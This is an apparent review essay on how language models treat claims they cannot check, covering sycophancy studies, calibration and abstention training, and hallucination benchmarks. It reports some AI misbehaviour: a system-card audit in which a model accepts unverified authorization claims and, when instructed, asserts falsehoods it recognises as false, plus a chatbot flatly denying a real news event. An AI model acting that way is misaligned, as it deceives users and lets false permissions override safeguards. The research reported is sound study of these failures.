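In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?", so the right answer was always yes. When X was false and the statement used "believe" or a similar verb, the models were right 48.3% of the time. Telling the models not to fact-check X raised accuracy to 80.7%, and telling them to fact-check it lowered accuracy to 37.2%. The models could therefore report the belief, but often answered whether X was true instead.

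The phrasing also mattered. "I vaguely remember that X" produced a gap of 50 percentage points between true and false claims, compared with 28 for "I believe that X". Among the five largest models, accuracy on false claims held up when the user was up to 80% confident, then fell by 18 to 48 points when the user was "100% confident".

A developer could use such an instruction, but it might stop an assistant from correcting errors that matter. In a real conversation, the assistant can acknowledge what the user said and correct it, for example with "You said 10%, though brain scans show activity throughout the brain". KaBLE's multiple-choice format gives no credit for this. Its claims are also all clearly true or clearly false, so it doesn't show how models treat a belief such as "I think my sister left at nine", where they have nothing to correct.

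### When the user knows more than the model

Guo and colleagues suggest that an assistant for physicians should be open to correction, while a diagnostic tool for patients should hold firmer, because patients generally lack medical expertise. This is sensible advice about diagnoses but bad advice about symptoms. A patient who says the pain began on Tuesday, not Thursday, is correcting the assistant about something only the patient felt. Physicians can also make mistakes, such as misplacing a decimal point in a dose, and the assistant should point them out however senior the physician is.

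How much to trust a claim depends on whether the speaker was in a position to know the particular fact, as users usually are about what they ate, where they live and what a colleague said to them.

Users can also misjudge themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scheme for classifying sycophancy separates agreement with claims about the outside world from agreement with a user's inflated or diminished view of themselves. An assistant can accept that a user gave a speech on Friday without accepting that it was the worst speech anyone had ever heard. The scheme also exempts text that a model writes on the user's behalf, such as a letter in a tenant's name, because the model isn't speaking as itself.

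### Permissions and MASK in Claude Mythos 5.1

A user who says "my manager has approved this" is reporting a private fact that might lead the assistant to do something it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, includes tests of how Mythos 5.1 handles such claims. In about 4,100 sessions, another AI model put Mythos 5.1 in simulated situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model scored the results.

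Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier Claude models. But it was more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify, and about as likely as its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic counts a model as accepting such a claim when it treats the claim as verified and then does something it would otherwise decline to do.

These results are compatible because the audit defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and a model can stop flattering users but still believe them too easily. Shapira and colleagues likewise found no consistent evidence that deferring to a user's false claims shares a mechanism with overpraising the user's work. The comparison with Opus 5 also fits their finding that Opus 5 is unusually hard to persuade, though they didn't test Mythos 5.1. The audit scores are mainly useful for comparing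 models, since most of the situations were artificial and Claude Mythos 5 did the judging.

Mythos 5.1 also did worse than other recent Claude models on MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). This test first establishes what a model believes about a claim, then pressures the model, through the user or the system prompt, to say something else. The honesty rate is the share of prompts on which the model doesn't contradict its belief.

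Anthropic traces the drop to system prompts that instructed Mythos 5.1 to assert falsehoods, for example that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the claim was false but went along with it, partly because it judged the response to be "low-harm". The lower score therefore mostly reflects obedience to instructions.

MASK therefore concerns claims that a model believes to be false, and it measures little about how models handle particulars for which they have no basis. If a model has no belief about when a landlord painted a stairwell, answering "3 May" doesn't contradict any belief. A model could get a perfect score on MASK and still invent such details whenever a user asked for them.

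### The denial of Nicolás Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why this had happened. According to extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had confused the user. The search service Perplexity also rejected the premise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

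That version of ChatGPT was trained on data up to September 2024, which only partly explains the error. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had failed to search the first time. Chatbots use automatic systems to decide which questions need a search, and companies don't disclose how these systems work. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so may have devoted less computing power to it.

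Within a couple of hours, Marcus found that the problem seemed to be fixed, and he suspected that OpenAI had patched it. Either account explains why ChatGPT lacked the news on the first morning, but not why it denied the capture. It could have replied that it had no information after September 2024. The question was also some evidence of the capture, because people who ask why a president was captured have usually just read that he was.

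A model can reasonably hesitate over such a surprising report if it then searches. Perplexity told the user that its information ran only to late 2025, but also that any such claims probably came from misinformation. CJR warns that replies like this could convince people who have read accurate news that they have been manipulated.

### How models respond to questions about recent events

Without a search, a model asked about an event after its cutoff can deny that it happened, as ChatGPT did, admit that it doesn't know, or make up an answer. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured how often models do each. They collected 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have reliably answered in advance, such as the date on which a particular actor died. They told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know, then put its scores in date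 order and used a statistical method to find where they suddenly dropped. The table shows how often some of the models declined to answer questions about events after the last drop in their scores.

| Model | Share of later questions declined |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 13% |

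The models at the bottom tried to answer most questions about events they had probably never read about, so nearly all of those answers must be guesses. Size seems to matter within the Gemma 3 family. But GPT-OSS-120B is much larger than either Gemma model and declined only a third of the questions, so training probably matters too. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

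Models need to accept accurate evidence about recent events as well as decline questions they can't answer. In the fact-checking test by Sun and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected about three-quarters of true claims about new events even when given accurate evidence. It was one of the hardest models to inform, though it was the most reliable at admitting ignorance in another test. One model's results on two different tests are weak evidence of a trade-off between these abilities, but they fit the pattern that Shapira and colleagues found with Opus 5.

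Models are also often wrong about where their knowledge ends. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, but OpenAI gives July 2024, and the model's scores dropped in September 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite error and went on claiming to know about events for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. An assistant that relied on its own sense of its cutoff could deny an event it should look up, or invent details of one it had never read about. Developers can partly avoid this problem by giving the model the current date and its measured cutoff.

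### A dialogue about a private fact

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to draft a letter to the landlord. The lease required the landlord to repaint the stairwell by 30 April, and the tenant says the painter finished on 3 May. The assistant writes that the work was three days late. The tenant objects, "No, he finished on 10 May, so it was eleven days late."

The assistant can't check the date in the objection, but it can check the calculation. The first late day was 1 May, so 10 May was the tenth.

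A sycophantic assistant might reply, "You're absolutely right, he finished on 10 May, which is eleven days late. I'm sorry for my mistake." It has accepted the wrong total, confirmed the new date as though it knew when he finished, and apologised for a date that came from the tenant.

A stubborn model might reply, "The work finished on 3 May and was three days late. I can't change the date without proof." The model calculates the delay correctly, but it demands proof of the tenant's second date after accepting the first without any, even though both come from the same person. People who correct themselves have usually noticed a mistake, so the second date is probably more accurate.

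A good reply would be, "I've changed the date to 10 May, which makes the work ten days late. You first wrote 3 May, so you may want to check the painter's invoice before you send this." The assistant accepts the tenant's date, which the tenant was in a position to observe, but holds firm on the number of days, which it can calculate. It mentions the discrepancy between the dates once, because the landlord may have an invoice too.

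If the tenant insists on eleven days, the assistant should show how it counted and keep the total at ten. If the tenant insists on 10 May, the assistant has no reason to argue. But if the tenant finds the invoice and reports that it says 8 May, the assistant should change the date again and say the work was eight days late, because the tenant has given it new evidence.

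## Training models to match confidence to knowledge

Developers can try to train models to be confident only when they have a basis for an answer, but some common training methods encourage confident guesses. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and software adjusts its parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the questions have known answers, developers usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. As on most benchmarks, a wrong guess then scores the same as "I don't know."

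Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B in this way on questions that combine facts from several passages. On six other sets of questions, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy (its calibration error) then grew from 40 to 46 percentage points. Its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, meaning its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

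Developers also train models on people's ratings of whole replies. If raters prefer "The school opened in 1961" to "It may have opened in 1961" and don't check the year, the model scores higher by dropping the hedge. Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, as GPT-4 did, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from raters preferring confident replies.

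### Fine-tuning on facts the model has not learned

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model further on example questions with good answers. If an example gives a stranger's birthday, the model practises stating a date it has no basis for. Researchers suspected that this teaches it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of examples containing facts new to the model. The model learned those facts slowly, and its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion to how many it had learned.

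In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result and looked for its cause. They counted an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it had already learned and 8,000 it hadn't, then tested it on other facts it had already learned. Its accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they fine-tuned it without the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

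The damage came mostly from names that resembled real ones. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places such as "Bergadena" were in particular countries, and it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy by 39 percentage points, compared with at most 4 points when the places had names like "Loc_fcfb46ee". This counts against the idea that the model had simply learned to guess, since the facts were equally unfamiliar in both cases. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer before this training, so they could not have detected whether it also became more likely to make up facts it didn't know, such as strangers' birthdays.

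Self-distillation reduced the loss to about 2 points. This method penalises the model for drifting from the word probabilities of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. A developer who only wants to teach a style of answering can instead update just the attention layers, which pass information between words. When only these layers were updated, the model learned about 1% of the new facts and kept its accuracy on the old ones at 93%.

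These results are a reason not to fine-tune an assistant on a letting agency's tenant records. Tenant records contain many ordinary names, so training on these records could corrupt what the model has stored about other people with similar names. Retrieval can supply the same records without changing the model's parameters.

### Rewarding an accurate confidence figure

Damani and colleagues' remedy, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

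*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*².

Multiplying out the brackets gives 2*pq* − *q*², which is the same as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is a squared difference, so it can only reduce the reward, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows this for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

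| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward when *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is *p*², which increases with *p*, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. That would not be true if developers rewarded calibration alone. An answer with an accurate confidence of 70% would then earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, the maximum.

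Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with accompanying passages. They removed one or both of the passages needed for the answer from two-thirds of the questions. The six other sets of questions covered trivia, obscure facts, maths, science and common sense.

| | Untrained | Rewarded for right answers only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: right answers | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
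| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other sets: right answers | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other sets: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other sets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the model's confidence much more accurate with almost no drop in correct answers. But on unfamiliar questions, its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

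RLCR also doesn't teach a model to abstain. A perfectly trained model asked for a stranger's birthday would name a date and give its confidence as 0.3%. The developer still needs a rule for withholding low-confidence answers.

### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

A developer could put the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Models don't follow such instructions well without special training. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even with a threshold of 10%.

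Earlier researchers tried to train this skill with the scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for an error, which makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above a threshold *t*. Their model abstained about equally often at every threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found out why and developed a better method, RLEC.

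The problem came from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular training algorithm. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. The final number determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

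Suppose a model tries a question eight times, gets it wrong four times and abstains four times.

| Threshold | Reward for an error | Group average | Standard deviation | Signal for an error, divided | Signal for an error, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −4.5 | 4.5 | −1 | −4.5 |

The division makes an error look equally bad at both thresholds whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome. A group with only one kind gives no signal. The threshold still has some effect only in groups that mix right answers, errors and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that these groups were rare and became rarer during training.

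They therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. That exposed another problem. The penalty for an error grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, from 9 points at 0.9 to 99 at 0.99, so a few errors at high thresholds can outweigh everything else the model is learning. To prevent this, they multiplied all three rewards by (1 − *t*)^*b*. When *b* is 1, a right answer earns 1 − *t* and an error loses *t*, which is never more than 1 point. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change whether answering gains or loses points on average, so the model should still answer exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

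The researchers raised *b* gradually from 0 to 1 during training. With *b* fixed at 0, the model's abstention rate swung sharply, and with *b* fixed at 1, the model hardly distinguished between thresholds.

He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

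RLEC did much worse on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the SimpleQA test of obscure facts. The larger model got 8.3% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was roughly 9%, hardly better. That was an average of 37 percentage points below the threshold, the same shortfall as for a model rewarded only for right answers. RLEC did make the model answer less often, which raised its average score from −0.31 to −0.13. But the model chose which questions to answer almost at random, and it would have scored 0 by always abstaining. According to He and colleagues, errors on such questions mostly reflect missing facts, which leaves the model little to base its choice on.

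Penalising errors can also make a model abstain from every question. If most of its early answers are wrong, abstaining scores better than answering. Once it abstains on every try, all its rewards are 0, so the training software has no differences in reward to learn from. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports that this safeguard can fail at the same time.

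### Using the model's own doubt in place of an answer key

RLCR and RLEC both need questions with known answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, trained models to abstain without any. They had each model answer a set of questions and recorded the probability it gave to each piece of its answer. Its confidence was the average of the logarithms,

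*s* = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₘ) / *m*.

For an answer in two pieces with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, *s* is −0.51, the same as if each piece had a probability of 0.6.

They then ranked the questions by *s*. They trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest confidence and to repeat its own answer, right or wrong, to the rest. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model to abstain on the questions it had got wrong, according to an answer key.

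They tested six Llama and Qwen3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 700 trivia questions about people and things that had not come up in training. The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Model | Wrong answers before training | After training with an answer key | After training on its own confidence | Questions still answered (own confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71% | 40% | 39% | 19% |
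| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 15% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 21% | 18% | 19% |

Asaria and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between the two kinds of training in any of the six models. Both kinds made the answers much more reliable, but the models declined to answer most of the questions.

The method can't catch confident errors, which made up most of the remaining wrong answers. It may even reinforce them, because it trains the model to repeat its confident answers. A model that had learned the village school's misprinted opening year would be trained further to output 1951.

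This method needs no answer key, so a developer could use it on private questions. If a model's guesses at the date of a paint job are scattered over the year, each date gets a low probability, and the model would learn to say it isn't sure. But if it gives a high probability to "white" when asked the colour of a stranger's stairwell, it would learn to keep saying "white". The developer also has to choose what share of the questions the model should decline. For private facts that the model has never encountered, the right share is 100%, but the developer can't learn that from ranking the questions by confidence.

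### Confidence in each claim of a long answer

A single confidence score is of little use for a biography, because the model may have learned the person's profession but not their date of birth. Even a refusal can contain invented details. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on things that don't exist, examined 64 replies in which models had abstained and found false or invented details about something related in 11 of them.

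Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to split its answer into separate claims and give a confidence for each. Their method, CURE, has three stages. In the first, the model learns the format from examples and practises making relevant, checkable claims. In the second, software checks each claim against web search results, and another model corrects only the confidence figures. In the third, Llama-3.1-8B learns to prefer the corrected version. Because both versions make the same claims, it can learn only from the difference in confidence.

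In the last stage, the model gains 0.4 points for each true claim and loses 0.6 for each false one. A claim with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* − 0.6 on average, so making it raises the model's expected score only if *p* is above 60%. The software excludes the confidence figures from this part of the training so that the model doesn't learn to inflate them. When Liu and Wang instead rewarded accuracy and calibration together, about 95% of the model's confidence figures rose above 0.9. Most of its claims were true by then, so it lost few points by claiming near-certainty about everything.

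On LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, the share of correct claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but AUROC slipped from 0.69 to 0.68 and calibration got worse. The model therefore wrote much more accurate biographies without becoming any better at telling which of its claims were wrong. (Liu and Wang took the untrained model's confidence from its word probabilities, so the two AUROC scores aren't strictly comparable.)

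CURE also lets a developer remove claims below a chosen confidence level and show the confidence scores for the rest. An assistant writing a councillor's biography could then include her party but leave out her birthplace if its confidence in the birthplace was too low.

### From public trivia to private facts

Developers can look up the answers to trivia questions, but they have no answer key for when a particular landlord painted a stairwell. If they train a model on trivia, they depend on the training carrying over to private questions. None of these studies tested that directly, but some tested whether it carries over to unfamiliar public subjects.

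Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state their confidence. For each training question, they sampled several answers, measured how well the answers agreed, and trained the models to state how often answers with that level of agreement were right. On new questions of the same kinds, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.17 while its accuracy stayed the same. Both models also improved on medical and legal questions, though by less.

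Models that had learned to give a numerical confidence for a single answer did not reliably get better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and vice versa. Training on both tasks together helped more broadly.

Transfer also depends on the details of the reward. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general factual questions and tested it on school maths. Training with only the squared-error part of a reward like RLCR's left calibration error on the maths at 33%, no better than the 32% before training. Training the model to match a confidence estimate based on how much its sampled answers varied reduced the error to 3%. Both versions separated right from wrong answers about equally well (AUROC 0.67), so they differed in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy.

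On a new set of questions, a trained system can even do worse than one that never answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate checker to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. On TriviaQA, the source of its training questions, the checker released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter released answers to 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On NQ-Open, another factual set, the checker still beat the simpler filter but scored below a system that always abstains.

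Training can also teach a model to notice when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model analyses that drew causal conclusions from inadequate evidence, and told it to act on them. Before training, the model correctly refused 25% of the time. After training, it refused in all 40 test cases and wrongly rejected only 1.1% of 281 sound claims. The study is small and other models judged the results, but it shows that a developer can train this kind of caution without a conventional answer key. However, the flaw was visible in the text, as with the dog's missing weight in AbstentionBench, whereas a gap in the model's memory is not.

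Damani and colleagues' training questions with missing passages are more like questions about private information. A model that has learned to lower its confidence when the relevant passage is absent might do the same when it searches a tenant's email and finds no mention of the painter.

Developers can also make an answer key for private questions without learning any private facts. They can invent a tenant and a landlord, ask when the stairwell was painted, and reward the model for saying that it has no information. They would also need to include conversations in which the tenant has already given the date, and reward the model for using it, or the model might learn to refuse every question about a private person. Yin produced a similar failure in a comparison group by shuffling the training examples so that the verdicts no longer matched the claims. The model learned to reject 91% of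 sound claims.

### Whether training improves awareness or only caution

Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and hardly at all by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. They cite an experiment in which models trained to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules did not learn to confess to hallucinations as well. They conclude that developers can't train a model to report errors it has no internal sign of. On this view, training a model to abstain mostly makes it more cautious.

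Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found a way to separate gains in abstaining from gains in answering. Suppose an untrained model would get 500 of 1,000 questions right, and a confidence filter withholds 300 of its answers. If 84% of those are wrong, the filter removes 252 errors and leaves 248 among the other 700 answers, an error rate of 35%. A model trained to abstain might also withhold 300 answers with the same 84% precision. If training has also corrected 35 more answers than it spoiled, 213 errors remain, or 30%. This improvement comes entirely from better answering, although it looks like better abstention.

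Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They used TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers and penalises errors. On average, 84.3% of the questions the trained models declined were ones they would have got wrong before training. For a filter that compared the meanings of repeated answers from the untrained models, the figure was 84.6%. The trained models made fewer errors because training had corrected some of their answers. The net gain was 5% of the questions they answered.

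Zhang and colleagues then rewarded models only for correct answers and added a separate filter based on the models' internal activity. When the systems answered the same share of questions, this combination had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8 to 9 points lower than those of two other abstention-training methods. Rewarding only correct answers can therefore work if something outside the model decides which answers to show. The training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but the filter kept most of its accuracy when the researchers refitted it to the trained model.

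Other results show that training does more than move the point at which a model abstains. Steyvers and colleagues raised AUROC without changing accuracy, which a shift in caution alone can't do. Terven and colleagues' checker released more answers, and a smaller share of them were wrong, at least on TriviaQA.

The two sides may be measuring different things. Before training, a model's stated confidence can be nearly useless, as with the AUROC of 0.54 that Damani and colleagues measured. Its word probabilities are often much more informative, and scored 0.73 to 0.86 in the six models Asaria and colleagues studied. Training can teach a model to put this existing signal into words, which helps users because they see only the words. In the studies by Damani, Jenane and their colleagues, stated confidence scored between 0.60 and 0.83 after training. These scores don't exceed the range of 0.70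 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found for existing methods, so there is little sign yet that training improves the signal itself. All of these models are far smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, which might do better.

The dispute matters most for facts that a model has partly learned, such as a councillor's birthplace. When asked for a stranger's birthday or the date of a paint job, the model gives up no correct answers by abstaining. If it answers, its errors are plain guesses, the kind of error that Cheang and colleagues found easiest to detect.

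## Measuring how models treat claims they cannot check

A developer who has trained a model to abstain needs to check whether it abstains on the right questions. The usual method is a closed-book test, in which the model answers from memory, without search or other aids. The tester compares each answer with a key and counts how many are right, wrong or missing. How the tester combines these counts can determine which of two models scores higher.

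### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short, exact answer. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

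One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough. "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

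net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

Suppose Model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 5. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and declines 35. Neither gives a partially correct answer. Both have a net score of 45, but their hallucination rates differ greatly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 70 − 25 = 45 | 55 − 10 = 45 |
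| Hallucination rate | 25 / 30 = 83% | 10 / 45 = 22% |
| Share of the answers given that are wrong | 25 / 95 = 26% | 10 / 65 = 15% |
| Score if an error cost 3 points | 70 − 75 = −5 | 55 − 30 = 25 |

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so Model A's 83% doesn't mean that 83% of its answers are wrong. Of the answers it gives, 26% are wrong. The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model B learned the answers to 20 of the questions it now declines, it would still make 10 errors, but its hallucination rate would go from 22% to 10 / 25, or 40%.

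The tie at 45 depends on the penalty of one point per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. With a penalty of three points (a threshold of 75%), Model B would be far ahead, and with no penalty, Model A would win. Jackson and colleagues considered cutting the penalty to half a point, which would lower the threshold to about 33%. They state in the prompt that an error is worse than an admission of ignorance, but not by how much. Kalai and colleagues oppose hiding the penalty this way.

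When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, though none of the tested models came close to doing that. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 39% of the questions right, more than Claude's 36%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%.

### Scores of the 2026 models

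Scores have risen a great deal since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for both net score and accuracy when it was released in June 2026, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that it ranked fifteenth at avoiding hallucination.

Fable 5 led because it had stored so many facts, even though it usually guessed when it lacked the answer. Artificial Analysis gave it an accuracy of 65% and a net score of 43. The difference between the two is the share of questions it got wrong, about 22%. That is about 63% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

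Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on the questions that Artificial Analysis has made public. The model abstained slightly less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic reported a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the scale used above, which is lower than Mythos 5's by less than the margin of error and higher than any other Claude model's. Artificial Analysis found a similar change in Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. Compared with Fable 5, accuracy rose from 65% to 67% and the share of wrong answers rose from about 22% to 24%, but the net score stayed at 43 and so did not show the change.

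Anthropic's score of 57 is not comparable with Artificial Analysis's 43. Anthropic used only the public tenth of the questions. It also tested the version of the model with fewer safeguards, whereas Fable 5.1 hands some questions to weaker models. The public questions had been online for months before the model's knowledge cutoff in June 2026, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training.

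In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with a version that dropped the public questions and those that had become too easy. Claude Opus 5.5 led on the new version with a net score of 48. The new version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy, at 79%. Its net score would be 58 even if it got every other question wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

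A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. On the old version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, with only about a billion parameters. It presumably declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer, which would have been most of the test.

Artificial Analysis now scores accuracy and avoiding hallucination separately in its overall ranking of models, and gives accuracy twice the weight. This breaks the tie between Models A and B. Out of 100, Model A would get (2 × 70 + 17) / 3, or about 52, and Model B would get (2 × 55 + 78) / 3, or about 63. But a model that declined every question would now get 33, because it would score 100 for avoiding hallucination.

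### How SimpleQA Verified scores an answer

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA that keeps 1,000 of its 4,326 questions. The original had some wrong answers in its key and many repetitive questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A typical question in the new set asks for the birthday of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim.

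The grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers out of all questions, and right answers out of those attempted. With *c* right answers, *N* questions and *A* attempts, it simplifies to

F1 = 2*c* / (*N* + *A*).

Model A's F1 score would be 140 / 195, or 72%, and Model B's would be 110 / 165, or 67%. So Model A, which guesses more, would get the higher score.

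The formula also shows when a guess pays. An extra guess with probability *p* of being right adds 1 to *A* and, on average, *p* to *c*. It raises the score if

2(*c* + *p*) / (*N* + *A* + 1) > 2*c* / (*N* + *A*).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

*p* > *c* / (*N* + *A*), which is half of F1.

Model B should therefore guess whenever it is more than 33% sure. GPT-5 Nano, which scored 14.4%, would gain from any guess with more than about a 7% chance of being right. F1 rewards guessing more in weaker models, although they have the most reason to hold back.

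Haas and colleagues published results for 13 models in September 2025. The table shows four of these models, with net scores calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 | −41.3 |
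| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.4 | −50.5 |

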